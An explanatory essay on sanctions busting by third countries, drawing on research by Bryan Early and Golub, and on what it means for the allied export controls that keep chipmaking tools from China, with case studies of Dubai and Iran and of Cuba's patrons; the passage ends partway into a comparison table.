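# Sanctions busting by third countries and their firms, and what it means for denying China chipmaking tools

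## What is sanctions busting, and what does a policy of technology denial need from other countries?

In December 2024 the US Commerce Department added the Chinese chipmaker SwaySure Technology to its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which exports need an American licence. An American company then needed a licence to sell SwaySure a machine for etching silicon, but its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron in most cases did not. According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML were "not legally obligated to stop selling" to SwaySure.

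In research on sanctions, the sender is the country that imposes a restriction (here, the United States), the target is the country being restricted (China), and a third party is any other country, or a firm based there. Sanctions busting is third-party trade with the target, or aid to it, beyond what would be normal without the sanctions. Much of this trade breaks no law, as the political scientist Bryan Early points out in *Busted Sanctions*. He gives an example from 2012. The European Union had cut Iran off from SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payments, so Iran took Turkish lira for its natural gas and bought gold with the money. Turkish gold exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Most of the couriers carried the gold in their hand luggage, because Emirati customs rules let each visitor bring in fifty kilograms.

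A country can be a sender for one product and a third party for another. The Netherlands is a sender for ASML's most advanced machines, because it has refused since 2019 to let the company ship them to China. It is a third party for Dutch machines that the United States wants to keep out of China but the Dutch government allows ASML to sell there. Most disputes over chipmaking tools concern countries that are both senders and third parties.

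An export control is narrower than full sanctions. It requires a seller to get a licence before shipping particular goods, and leaves banking, imports and most other trade alone. Where officials announce a "presumption of denial" for licence applications, the requirement works as a ban. A government can apply the requirement to every buyer of a product in a country (a country-wide control), or only to named buyers and uses (an end-user control). The difference matters for chipmaking because many machines can make both old and new kinds of chip. Engineers grade chip processes by "node", a figure in nanometres (nm) that falls as the chips get more advanced. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how the American rules of 2022 applied to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC could expect a refusal for any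 American tool for its 14 nm factories, but could still buy dual-purpose tools for its 28 nm factories.

### Ordinary trade, backfilling, diversion and aid

People who complain that China "still gets the tools" may have any of four things in mind, and each calls for a different response.

The largest is ordinary trade that the sender never stopped. The House Select Committee found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on the products and services of the five biggest toolmakers, 39% of their combined revenue. That figure sometimes passes for a measure of how badly the controls leak. It is a poor one, since it includes sales that no government restricts and sales that Washington approved. Even a sale to a company on the Entity List may have the sender's blessing: between January 2021 and December 2024 one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates, and the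 Commerce Department granted 110 and refused 22. (The rest were pending or went back to the company without a decision.)

The SwaySure case makes legal backfilling possible, in which a third-party supplier makes a sale that the sanctioning country's rules forbid its own firms to make. Showing that this has happened requires evidence that an American firm could have made the sale, that an American rule stopped it, and that the foreign firm took the order. A foreign company's rising sales in China are not enough. No one involved has to break a law, and the House Select Committee on the CCP said explicitly that it was not accusing any toolmaker of violating American, Dutch or Japanese rules.

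The sender's own companies can divert goods illegally. The Reuters reporters Freifeld and Ward described how Applied Materials, a Californian toolmaker, sent ion implanters (machines that fire charged atoms into silicon) to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to SMIC without the required licence. The Commerce Department counted 56 illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022, worth about $126 million. The company agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-highest penalty ever imposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, according to the bureau (*Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2026). Buyers also divert goods. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, the telecoms company Huawei and others had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive American exporters about where equipment would end up (*Understanding the Biden Administration’s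 Updated Export Controls*).

State aid to the target is the rarest of the four. Early distinguishes trade-based busting, mostly done by private firms for profit, from aid-based busting, in which a government spends its own money to help the target hold out. His standard example of aid-based busting is the Soviet Union's support for Cuba under American sanctions. The Select Committee puts the public money in China's chip industry at about $100 billion over three rounds of a single state fund, but this is not aid-based busting because the money comes from the target itself.

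A government can pursue diversion with inspectors and fines, but these are useless against backfilling because the seller is obeying the law of the country it sells from. The sanctioning government has to either persuade that country to change its law or claim authority over the sale itself.

### The tools and who makes them

A chip begins as a thin disk of silicon called a wafer, which goes through hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines. Deposition tools lay down films, in some cases one layer of atoms at a time. Lithography machines print the circuit on the wafer by shining light through a patterned plate or reflecting it off one. Etching tools then carve the pattern into the material, cleaning tools remove stray particles, and inspection tools detect faults far smaller than a virus. The Select Committee estimates that five companies sell 80–85% of this equipment.

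| Toolmaker | Home country | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | Most types of tool, but not lithography |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement |
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Etching, deposition, cleaning, and the coating and developing of wafers |

Lithography is an exception, because no American firm on the list makes lithography machines. ASML has about 83% of the market, and its competitors are Canon and Nikon of Japan. So when ASML sells a machine to a Chinese factory that American firms are barred from supplying, it usually takes no sale from an American rival. Such a sale isn't backfilling, but it is still a gap in the denial of the technology, and it may undermine the effort to slow China more than backfilling does. Tokyo Electron competes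 with all three American companies, so it is a better place to look for backfilling.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes, produce their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and cost up to nearly $400 million each. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are an older generation. The best of them, immersion DUV machines, can print finer features than a single pass allows through multipatterning, in which a factory prints one layer in several passes. SMIC makes 7 nm chips this way, including AI chips for Huawei, but with more waste and at lower volume than EUV would allow. China long had no immersion machine of its own, but in July 2026 American chip shares fell on a report that a Chinese company had begun producing one, according to China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough*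 (2026).

Chipmaking tools matter for AI because developers train and run AI models on large numbers of advanced chips, the best of which the United States restricts for sale to China. As CSIS observes, there is little point in withholding the chips while selling the machines that make them. Those machines account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new chip factory, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a short guide from IAPS, an AI policy institute. IAPS expects China's own output of AI chips in 2026 to be only 1–2% of what American companies produce, and attributes this to the tool controls. The controls probably explain much of the gap, but not all of it, because AI chips also need a special fast memory, which the United States has restricted separately since 2024. Some of the estimates that the Select Committee cites treat this memory as the tighter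 limit on Huawei's production.

### The controls so far

The United States began by targeting single companies and a single machine. It put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018, persuaded the Dutch government to block EUV exports in 2019, and listed SMIC in 2020. On 7 October 2022 it restricted a whole set of tools for advanced chips across all of China, at first acting alone. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join in January 2023 and introduced their own rules, which differ in some respects from the American ones. The Dutch rules stopped sales of ASML's three best immersion DUV models late in 2023. On 2 December 2024 the United States added 140 organisations to the Entity List and widened its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The widened rule can cover any chipmaking tool that contains a chip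 made with American equipment, which in practice means nearly every tool in the world, but it exempts exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026) found no substantive update since. The MATCH Act is a bill to close what Senator Ricketts's office (2026) calls "Allied Asymmetry". It was still a proposal on 4 December 2026, when People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reported the Dutch prime minister's objections to it.

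### Coercion and denial

Early defines economic sanctions as restrictions on commerce meant to compel a change in behaviour, such as a halt to a weapons programme. In the datasets he cites, the target gives way only about 23 to 34% of the time. By that definition, the chip controls are barely sanctions. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, set the aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" over China in advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on these policies, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that the rules that followed were meant to "deny and degrade" China's ability to make such chips. Beijing could not end the controls by conceding some point, because their purpose is to delay China's progress. This approach, called technology denial, can succeed even if the target never changes its policy.

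Third parties weaken coercive sanctions and technology denial in different ways. Suppose a middleman sells the target everything that the sender withholds, at a markup of 30%. A coercive sanction loses much of its force, but the target still pays more and may yet concede to avoid the markup. Denial fails outright, because a government that regards chips as a strategic priority will pay the 30% and get the machine. The success of denial depends on whether the target can get something equivalent, in what numbers and how soon. Success rates for coercive sanctions count concessions, so they cannot simply be applied to chip controls.

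Just after the allied deal of January 2023, CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the equipment American firms could no longer sell it, but might need as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. CSIS was also worried about products that Dutch and Japanese companies did not yet make. They had stayed out of several American specialities because development would have cost billions or tens of billions of dollars and won them only a small, unprofitable share of the market. With American firms shut out of China, the same investment might pay, and the new competitors could then take on American firms everywhere else. CSIS shows no calculation for its estimate, and a year or two looks optimistic for projects of that size, though it is more believable for tools that Tokyo Electron or ASML already made. But the mechanism is sound, so a country imposing export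 controls has to consider what foreign firms could build as well as what they sell today. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary when the 2024 rules came out, said that in writing them she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea".

Technology denial has an advantage over an ordinary embargo because it needs the cooperation of fewer countries. Almost anyone can sell gold or wheat, so when a country imposing sanctions closes off one supplier, others can replace it. Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99% of the world market for the main types of lithography machine in 2019, so Washington needed the agreement of very few governments. The drawback is that any one of those governments can undo the policy alone.

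Sanctions busting undoes less of a denial policy's effect when the substitute is inferior to the denied tool. SMIC had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month, but at the end of 2024, without EUV, it was making only in the low tens of thousands, according to CSIS. The controls had not stopped production, although one senior official had claimed they would, but a shortfall that large is the kind of result a policy of delay is meant to produce.

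The other governments also have to move quickly. The United States and its allies have updated their chip controls about once a year, CSIS notes, while Chinese buyers start stockpiling as soon as they see a rule coming. When Reuters reported in late July 2024 that the fast memory used in AI chips was a likely next target, large-scale buying was under way by early August, four months before the rule appeared. Governments also cannot take back tools already installed in Chinese factories, but those tools still need spare parts and repairs, which ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at the factories to provide. A sender that wants to deny the use of old machines as well as the purchase of new ones therefore needs its allies to restrict servicing too.

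## Why do firms and governments outside a dispute trade with a sanctioned country?

When a government imposes sanctions, it pulls its own firms out of a market, but the customers still want the goods and now have fewer sellers to choose from. Early's theory of sanctions busting centers on firms in other countries that want this business, with governments mostly protecting those firms. Gary Hufbauer and his co-authors, who compiled one of the main sanctions datasets, had earlier focused on governments. They wrote of "black knights", third countries that deliberately help a target withstand sanctions, and thought the motive was mainly political. The two theories give a government imposing sanctions different countries to worry about.

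### From scarcity to trade

Sanctions worsen the target's terms of trade, so it pays more for its imports and earns less from its exports. *Why Busted Sanctions Lead to Broken Sanctions Policies*, the opening part of Early's book, describes how this happens. The target's firms lose suppliers and buyers that suited them and have to find others, who can demand better terms for themselves. The damage is worst at the start, when nobody yet knows the risks of the new arrangements. The firms then press their government to compensate them, protect them or get the sanctions lifted, so both the firms and their government want replacement trade quickly.

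Sanctions make the target pay more for goods, and third-party firms can profit from this by selling their own goods in place of the sender's or by buying the sender's goods and reselling them. The economists Kaempfer and Lowenberg, cited by Early (2006) in *International Trade and Economic Conflict*, observed that the more sanctions damage the target's terms of trade, the more a country stands to gain by continuing to trade with it. A sender that tightens its sanctions therefore also raises the reward for getting round them. Early (2016), in *Statecraft and the Limitations of Economic Sanctions*, points out that much of the business the sender's firms lose goes to their foreign competitors. But harsh sanctions can also disrupt a target's commerce so badly that foreign firms stay away. Golub (2020), in *Improving Analyses of Sanctions Busting*, cites a study by Raul Caruso in which the target's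 trade with the other G7 countries rose after moderate American sanctions and fell after severe ones.

The firms that enter are those that can serve the target cheaply, which depends heavily on where they operate. A trading company can often choose its base. Early lists the costs it would want to keep down: finding a partner, agreeing a contract, checking that the partner keeps to it, and enforcing it if the partner doesn't. Sanctions raise all of these costs by creating a lot of uncertainty. So traders look for a place close to the target, with old commercial ties to it, a busy port and light regulation. A busy port also makes a few diverted shipments hard to trace. Firms from many countries, including the sender, may end up in the same place.

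Governments in those places have reasons to protect the trade. They usually do this by keeping the rules friendly and shielding traders from the sender's attempts to stop them, rather than by subsidising the trade. Drawing on research about how leaders stay in power, Early argues that a leader may favour the sender's cause, but the businesses that profit from the target are constituents, and if the profits are large enough the leader puts their interests first. Early takes a clear example, Botswana, from the work of Jack Parson. Its government opposed apartheid and publicly supported sanctions on South Africa, but Botswana's growth depended on South African business, and the government tolerated extensive sanctions busting by its own private sector.

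Finally, the target's firms choose their new trading partners. In an essay for Cato Unbound, *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies*, Early argues that it costs these firms less to concentrate on a few partners than to search all over the world. The best partners have large markets that can absorb the target's exports and readily supply substitutes for what the sender withholds. A small number of countries should therefore account for most of the sanctions busting in any one dispute.

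Early follows South Africa's trade under American sanctions from 1985 to 1991 with four countries, each of which had at least 5% of South Africa's total trade. In rough outline, West German and Japanese trade with South Africa rose soon after the sanctions began, and British and Italian trade picked up a few years later, as the German and Japanese trade declined. All four governments had limited sanctions of their own in force at the time. Early calls the pattern suggestive, which seems right, since trade figures alone can't show that the American sanctions caused the increases.

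### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, but they show how a firm might weigh the profit from busting against the risk. A sender bars its own companies from selling a product to the target. A firm in a third country could pick up $500 million of extra sales, and with its rivals gone it could keep 40% of that, or $200 million, as profit. The sender threatens to punish foreign firms that make such sales. The firm reckons that a penalty, including lost business in the sender's market, would cost it $2 billion. If *p* is the chance of a penalty, the sale is worth making when

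$200 million > *p* × $2 billion,

which means when *p* is below 10%.

Suppose the firm's home country has no special relationship with the sender, and the managers see a 12% chance of a $2 billion penalty. The expected loss is $240 million, more than the $200 million profit, so they turn the business down. If the same firm were based in a country that hosts one of the sender's naval bases, a penalty would start a quarrel with a government that the sender needs, and the managers would put the chance at only 2%. The expected loss would fall to $40 million, and the firm would sell.

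Changing one number at a time gives some less obvious results:

- If harsher sanctions push the margin up to 60%, the profit is $300 million and the break-even chance rises to 15%. The firm with no alliance behind it now sells too.
- If the extra sales are only $50 million, the profit at a 40% margin is $20 million. That is less than the $40 million expected loss, so even the ally's firm declines.
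- If the firm earns so much in the sender's market that a penalty would cost it $20 billion, a 2% chance means an expected loss of $400 million. It declines as well, alliance or no alliance.

The firm's home government can forbid the sale, ignore it or defend the firm. Suppose it values the trade at $300 million, counting wages and taxes as well as profit, and retaliation against the whole country would cost it $5 billion. If it thinks the chance of retaliation is 1%, the expected loss is $50 million, so letting the firm sell has an expected net gain of $250 million. Defending the firm openly also makes a penalty less likely, because the sanctioning government can no longer punish the firm without confronting the home government. That protection can make the firm more willing to sell, and the value of the sales can give the government more reason to protect it.

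But a government might also care whether the sale makes the target more dangerous. If it put that danger at more than $250 million, it would stop the sale. Much of the disagreement between Early and the realists is about how large that danger usually is.

### Why the sender's allies might be the worst offenders

*Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* (Early 2009) reported that a sender's close allies were more likely than other states to bust its sanctions, though most people would expect them to be its most reliable helpers. (The next section examines the statistics.) Early's explanation, which the invented example illustrates, is that the sender gets long-term benefits from its alliances, such as bases and diplomatic support, and would risk them by punishing an ally over trade. Its threats against allies are therefore less believable. Allied governments can also use the alliance as political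 cover for their traders, and firms from elsewhere have a reason to move their operations to allied territory.

*Alliances and Trade with Sanctioned States* (Early, 2012) later narrowed the prediction, arguing that the effect of an alliance depends on how much the third party's commerce relies on the target. Allies go along with the sanctions when this costs them little, and use the alliance as cover when the commercial benefits are high. The same reason explains why the firm with $50 million of extra sales behaved differently from the firm with $500 million. An ally's good record on sanctions that cost it little is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave when it has a large market to lose.

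The American sanctions on Iran in 2018 tested more recently how far the cover extends. President Trump warned that anyone doing business with Iran would not be doing business with the United States. Golub notes from press reports at the time that all of Iran's largest oil customers were also American partners on other major security and diplomatic questions, which was an obvious weakness in the threat. The European Union told its companies not to follow the American sanctions, and Britain, France and Germany set up a trading system called Instex to get round them. Early would expect this, but the analysts Golub cites thought Instex would have extremely limited practical effects, and two former US National Security Council members lamented that the Europeans had been unable or unwilling to circumvent the sanctions.

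Something similar had happened in 1992, when Congress extended the Cuban embargo to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Canada and Britain forbade companies on their territory to comply, but many did anyway, according to research by Rodman that Early discusses. Foreign firms with large investments in the United States were generally the most responsive to American threats. In the invented example, these are the firms that face a $20 billion penalty. An allied government can protect itself from the sender much more easily than it can protect a company that depends on the sender's customers, so a sender can sometimes bypass the ally's political cover by threatening companies directly.

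An alliance might also give the sender some influence over its partner. *Do US Military Deployments Reduce Sanctions Busting?* summarises a recent study in *Foreign Policy Analysis* of countries that host American troops. Larger and longer deployments were associated with less busting, but only where the host had a formal defence pact with the United States. If an alliance only protected the partner from punishment, one might expect more busting where deployments are larger, because the sender has more to lose in a quarrel with a country where it keeps many troops.

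### The realist alternative

Realists in international relations hold that states must look after their own security, since no higher authority will do it for them, and that this governs their other choices, including whom they trade with. Joanne Gowa and others argue that a country can spend some of its gains from trade on its armed forces, so a government has reason to steer commerce towards allies and away from rivals. A government that has a defence pact with the sanctioned country has another motive, because helping an ally makes the ally more likely to help in return. Golub adds that it also shows the government's other allies that it keeps its promises.

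In 2006, Early set out the realist predictions in detail to test them against commercial ones. The comparison below simplifies both accounts.

| Third party's position | Realist prediction | Commercial prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ally of the sender | Trades less with the target | Trades more, if it has much business there |
| Ally of the target | Trades more | Trades more |
| Rival of the target | Trades less | Trades if it pays |
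| Rival of the sender | Trades more, or sends aid | Trades if it pays |
| Neighbour with old commercial ties | Depends on its alignment | Trades more |

Realists also expect more black knights when two blocs divide the world, because each bloc then has a stronger reason to rescue anyone the other attacks. The United States played this role when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Three years after fighting a war against Germany, the Americans supplied the city by air at great expense, which no trader would have taken on for profit.

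Both accounts predict that the target's allies will help it, so finding that they do doesn't help decide between the accounts. The useful cases are the sender's allies and the target's rivals, and the later evidence on them is mixed. In Early's own 2012 analysis, rivalry between a third party and the target reduced busting, as a realist would predict. The United Arab Emirates in the 1990s is an especially useful case because it was both an American partner and a rival of Iran.

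### The UAE and Iran

Dubai, one of the seven emirates of the UAE, was trading with Iran long before the United States first imposed sanctions on Iran in 1979. Around 1900 its ruler attracted merchants from the Persian port of Lingah by promising them duty-free trade after Persia had introduced a tariff. By 1985 Dubai had the world's largest man-made port, at Jebel Ali, and a free zone next to it where foreign companies could store and repackage goods without paying duty. Only 400 km of water separates Dubai from Bandar Abbas, Iran's main port, and small wooden trading boats called dhows cross it with very little supervision. US sanctions were mostly partial through the 1980s, but in 1995 the United States banned nearly all trade with Iran. In 2004 Dubai's declared exports to Iran came to $7.3 billion, according to Early, which was about 35% of its total exports and almost twice what it sold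 to its next-largest customer. American firms also used Dubai to reach Iran. The UAE had no export-control law, so much of what the United States regarded as illicit was legal there.

The UAE's trade with Iran grew even though the Emirati government had strong security reasons to keep Iran weak. Iran occupied three islands in the Persian Gulf that the UAE claimed, and in 1992 declared full sovereignty over them. In 1994 the UAE signed a defence accord with the United States, whose navy called at Jebel Ali. The UAE came to see Iran as its chief military threat, and in 1997 it began a ten-year, $15 billion programme to modernise its forces. A realist would expect a country in this position to cut its trade with Iran, or at least to block goods with a military use. But the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan used a company in the Jebel Ali free zone to repackage centrifuge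 parts bound for Iran and Libya. Early argues that the Emirati authorities let private firms carry on a profitable business, and doesn't suggest that they wanted Iran to have the bomb.

The US response fits the idea of political cover quite well. The US government knew about the trade but was unwilling to endanger a military relationship it increasingly valued. It agreed to sell the UAE 80 F-16 fighters and advanced air-to-air missiles, although the UAE had no system to control re-exports of sensitive technology.

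It is harder to say whether the alliance increased the busting. Early observes that the trade accelerated after 1994, but the full American embargo followed in 1995. An increase in the late 1990s could come from the cover that the accord gave or from the higher profits that the embargo created, and one country's history can't separate two causes that began only a year apart. There is also some doubt about whether to call the accord an alliance. Early's book treats it as the start of one, but his 2006 thesis noted that it was an executive agreement and not a treaty, and the dataset in the thesis did not count it as a defence pact.

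Dubai was also becoming a general trade hub in those years, so some of the growth in its trade with Iran would probably have happened without sanctions. Golub objects that research on sanctions busting has to compare a country's trade under sanctions with what would be normal for that country. Askari and colleagues, whom Early cites, estimate that Emirati middlemen charged an extra $5 million to $20 million a year from 1996 to 1999, assuming a 20% markup. That implies at most about $100 million of resold American goods a year, very little next to the $7.3 billion of exports in 2004. The estimate covers only recorded growth in American exports after 1995 and leaves out smuggling and goods from other countries, so the true gains were surely larger. Even so, a good part of Dubai's trade with Iran may have been ordinary.

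A realist could also reply that the UAE was following a security policy all along. It armed itself against Iran while giving Iranians a reason not to attack. By 2005 more than 4,600 Iranian firms were operating in Dubai, and Early himself says such investments left Iran with less to gain from aggression. This explains the general openness to Iranian business fairly well, but not why the authorities tolerated trade in nuclear parts.

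Each emirate in the UAE had wide freedom in economic policy, and they differed over Iran. Ras al-Khaimah, which claimed two of the islands, was much more hostile to Iran than Dubai was. Dubai had the ports and the Iranian merchants, and as it grew richer its policy towards Iran became in effect the policy of the whole federation. This is close to the mechanism Early describes, in which commercial interests inside a country outweigh its foreign policy, but here those interests worked through a powerful emirate with a foreign policy of its own. By Early's account, American pressure began to curb the trade after 2006.

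### When a government pays to help

Aid-based busting often costs the helper's government money for years, in grants, cheap loans, subsidised prices or military supplies. Early cites estimates that China sent North Korea an average of 195,000 tons of food a year between 1996 and 2005, and that its total aid was $100–200 million a year from 1990 to 2005, possibly much more. In some years China also provided over 70% of North Korea's oil imports.

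Aid also goes to the target's government, which can spend it on the supporters it most needs to keep, whereas trade mostly reaches firms and consumers. But a target that relies on a single patron is in danger if that patron stops paying. North Korea depended on the Soviet Union by the late 1980s and could no longer feed its people when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Early's original theory gives three necessary conditions for extensive aid of this kind. The government must have a strong political motive, such as an ideological stake in the outcome, and money to spare. It must also have no workable way of helping through trade, because a government that could profit from frustrating the sender would have little reason to lose money doing so. Even a government that meets all three conditions may decide not to help, so the target's leaders often have to seek patrons.

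Cuba has had several patrons since the United States imposed sanctions on it in 1960. Early compares four cases: the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War, Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, and China again after the Cold War. The first three fit the theory, because each government wanted the American sanctions to fail, had the resources to help and lacked a workable commercial alternative. Fidel Castro actively recruited them. The patrons helped Cuba openly, and Chávez widely publicised his government's help.

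After the Cold War, China had the motive and the money to send Cuba aid. It could also trade with Cuba, and it did both. Early revised his theory so that a government may use aid to supplement trade as well as to replace it. He calls the revision minor, which seems a little generous, since one exception is enough to refute a claim that a condition is necessary, and this was one case out of four. China's later dealings with North Korea look similar. Much of the growth in their trade was commercial, but Beijing is thought to have kept subsidising part of it. The conditions about motive and money still hold. The third condition, that trade is not an option, is better read as a preference for the cheaper method, which a rich and determined government can afford to ignore.

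Many more countries traded with Cuba than gave it aid, and most of these trading partners were on the opposite side of the Cold War from Cuba. In an essay for Cato Unbound, Early names Japan, Britain, Spain, Canada and France, all American allies, as commercial supporters of Castro's government during and after the Cold War. The sanctions thus led communist patrons to help Cuba for political reasons and American allies to trade with it for profit. Although the patrons were few, Early judges that their help was essential to Cuba's long resistance. When Soviet aid ended, Cuba found new patrons in Venezuela and China, and expanded its trade with Canada, Mexico and much of Europe.

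## Which countries bust sanctions, and how much does it reduce the chance that sanctions work?

Cuba got support from America's adversaries and traded with America's allies. One embargo can't show whether that pattern is typical, so researchers have compared dozens of sanctions at a time. They mostly study American sanctions, because the United States imposes far more than any other country, and take most of their cases from a list compiled by Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues. Even when they use the same list, they disagree about which countries bust sanctions, partly because they measure sanctions busting differently.

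### Trade with the rest of the world

The simplest measure is whether the target's trade with other countries rises or falls once sanctions begin. The results conflict, especially for harsh sanctions. Caruso found that under harsh sanctions, the other G7 countries traded less with the target between 1960 and 2000. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott (2007) looked at trade in 1999 and, by Golub's account, found that American sanctions often reduced the target's trade with all its partners, but almost as often increased its trade with third parties, especially when the sanctions were severe. Yang and colleagues found that the target's trade with the European Union fell between 1980 and 2003, but that busting grew gradually as the sanctions continued.

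In Golub's data, the effect of severity seems to have changed over time. Comprehensive sanctions cut finance, exports and imports at once. Up to 1991, the target's trade with countries other than the United States was about 19% higher under comprehensive sanctions than under partial ones, but from 1992 to 2006 it was about 28% lower. One likely reason is that some of the harshest sanctions of the 1990s, such as those on Iraq, had United Nations backing, so other governments had also agreed to cut their trade. This doesn't reconcile the two older studies, though, since Hufbauer and his co-authors found their increases in 1999.

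### Early's profile of a buster

In *Why Busted Sanctions Lead to Broken Sanctions Policies*, Bryan Early uses trade statistics to identify countries that bust sanctions. He counts a country as a trade-based buster if it is a major trading partner of the target and has greatly increased its trade with the target since the sanctions began. According to *Sanctions Enforcement*, a set of lecture notes on this research, Early set the threshold for a major partner at 5% in a 2011 article and used a three-year running average. The lecturer asks what justifies either number and whether the results would hold with different ones.

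Under this cutoff, a country with 4% of the target's trade never counts as a sanctions buster, however fast its sales to the target grow. Ten such countries could together replace a large part of what the sender withholds, and none would count. The rule also misses smuggling, as Early acknowledges.

Early's 2009 finding about the sender's allies came from 77 sanctions cases between 1950 and 1990. The target's allies were also more likely than other states to bust sanctions. His 2012 study, which linked the allies' busting to their trade dependence, covered American sanctions from 1950 to 2000. Golub reports that Early also found more busting between democracies and after the Cold War, and less by countries that were weak relative to the United States or in a military dispute with the target.

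For his book, Early examined 96 episodes of American sanctions from 1950 to 2002. The countries most likely to bust the sanctions had large, open economies, were near the target and already had commercial ties with it. Allies of either the United States or the target were also more likely to do so. Britain, Canada and Japan fit this profile.

A large, open economy will trade heavily with a neighbor whether or not the neighbor is under sanctions. Early's rule partly accounts for this by requiring that trade increase. But trade between two countries can also increase because their economies are growing, and allies of the United States may have had fast-growing trade with everyone. Calling an increase sanctions busting therefore requires an estimate of how much the two countries would have traded without the sanctions.

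### Measuring against normal trade

This is the main argument of Golub's 2020 paper. Canada had a defence pact with the United States by 1950, ten years before the sanctions on Cuba. If a researcher found that American allies such as Canada traded more with Cuba in the 1960s than other countries did, the extra trade could be busting or a habit that began well before 1960. If the alliance encouraged busting, the trade gap between allies and other countries should have widened when the sanctions started.

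Economists usually estimate normal trade with a gravity model, so called by analogy with Newton's law. Trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with whatever separates them, such as distance, language or hostility. Golub adds sanctions to the model. For a single characteristic of the third party, called *X* here, it looks like this:

trade = exp(*pair* + *g* × size + *s* × *S* + *a* × *X* + *b* × *S* × *X*) × error

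The function exp raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets, so each term multiplies trade by some factor. *Pair* is a constant for each pair of countries. "Size" stands for two terms, one for the countries' GDPs and one for their populations. *S* is 1 in years when the target is under American sanctions and 0 otherwise. If *X* is a defence pact with the United States, it is 1 for allies and 0 for everyone else.

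The pact multiplies trade by exp(*a*) in a normal year and by exp(*a* + *b*) in a year with sanctions. So *a* is the ordinary difference between allies and other countries, and *b* is the extra difference under sanctions. Only *b* is evidence about busting, and a model without the last term can't separate it from *a*.

Golub's full model has the same two terms for seven characteristics:

- a defence pact with the United States
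- a defence pact with the target
- trade dependence, meaning the share of the third party's total trade that it does with the target
- a US pact and trade dependence in combination
- the strength of the United States relative to the third party
- whether the third party and the target are both democracies
- whether they are in a military dispute

The data run from 1950 to 2006 and cover 122 episodes of American sanctions, with 71 targets and 199 third parties. Golub wanted to let every effect change at the end of the Cold War, but a single model with all the extra terms would not run. Golub therefore fitted separate models for 1950–1991, with about 246,000 yearly observations of total trade, and 1992–2006, with about 144,000. Comparing them shows how the results differ between the periods but doesn't formally test the difference.

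Many older gravity studies used the logarithm of trade, which is undefined when trade is zero, so they dropped those observations. But these are often the cases where sanctions worked best. In the 1970s, the Bahamas depended on Libya for a larger share of its trade than any other country did. The United States sanctioned Libya in 1978, and from 1988 the Bahamas and Libya did not trade at all. Golub uses Poisson regression, which keeps the observations with zero trade.

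The other choice is to give each pair of countries its own constant, so the model compares two countries' trade under sanctions with their trade at other times. This rules out many false explanations, but the constant also absorbs everything about a pair that never changes, including distance. The main model also has no term for whether large economies respond differently to sanctions. Golub's results therefore can't confirm or refute Early's finding that large, nearby economies are the most likely busters. Other evidence, such as the history of Dubai, probably supports that finding better than it supports the rest of Early's profile.

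### Allies after the Cold War

Golub's most robust evidence of sanctions busting is on US allies' exports to sanctioned countries after 1991. The calculation below is for an ally that does 1% of its trade with the target, so the terms that involve trade dependence are multiplied by 0.01.

| Term | Without sanctions | With sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| US defence pact | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Pact × dependence (0.415 × 0.01) | 0.004 | 0.004 |
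| Pact × sanctions | – | 0.310 |
| Pact × sanctions × dependence (1.523 × 0.01) | – | 0.015 |
| Total effect of the pact | 0.166 | 0.491 |

A US pact goes with about 18% more exports to a country that is not under sanctions and about 63% more to one that is. The ratio of 1.63 to 1.18 is about 1.38, or exp(0.325), where 0.325 is the difference between the coefficients. The paper's text describes these figures as imports from the target, but the coefficients are the ones for exports to it.

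The 38% is how much the gap between allies' exports and other countries' exports widened, not how much allies' exports rose. Suppose two countries each do 1% of their trade with the target, and the United States is seven times as strong as either of them. Neither has a pact or a dispute with the target, and at least one country in each pair is not a democracy. Golub's coefficients imply that when sanctions begin, the country without a US pact exports about 12% less to the target and the US ally exports about 22% more, though Golub doesn't work out this case. Both figures are rough. The estimate of the gap is more reliable, but given its standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to about 60%.

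The effect on total trade is smaller, about 19% by the same method, and it disappears in one of Golub's alternative specifications. The effect on allies' exports to the target holds in all of them. There is no clear effect on allies' imports from the target. Golub notes that the United States disrupts its own exports to targets more often than its imports from them, which might explain why the busting appears in allies' exports. The export result is the relevant one for export controls.

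Golub also concludes that the allies' busting grew with their dependence on the target, as Early had predicted, but the evidence for this is weaker. The gap is about 59% at 10% dependence, compared with 38% at 1%, but that increase comes entirely from the coefficient of 1.523, which has a standard error of 1.171, so the true figure could easily be zero. The data support the claim that allies exported more to sanctioned countries than their normal trade would predict, but not that the most dependent allies did so most.

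### Where Golub and Early disagree

The table compares Early's results, taken from all three of his studies, with Golub's.

| Third party | Early | Golub, 1950–1991 | Golub, 1992–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
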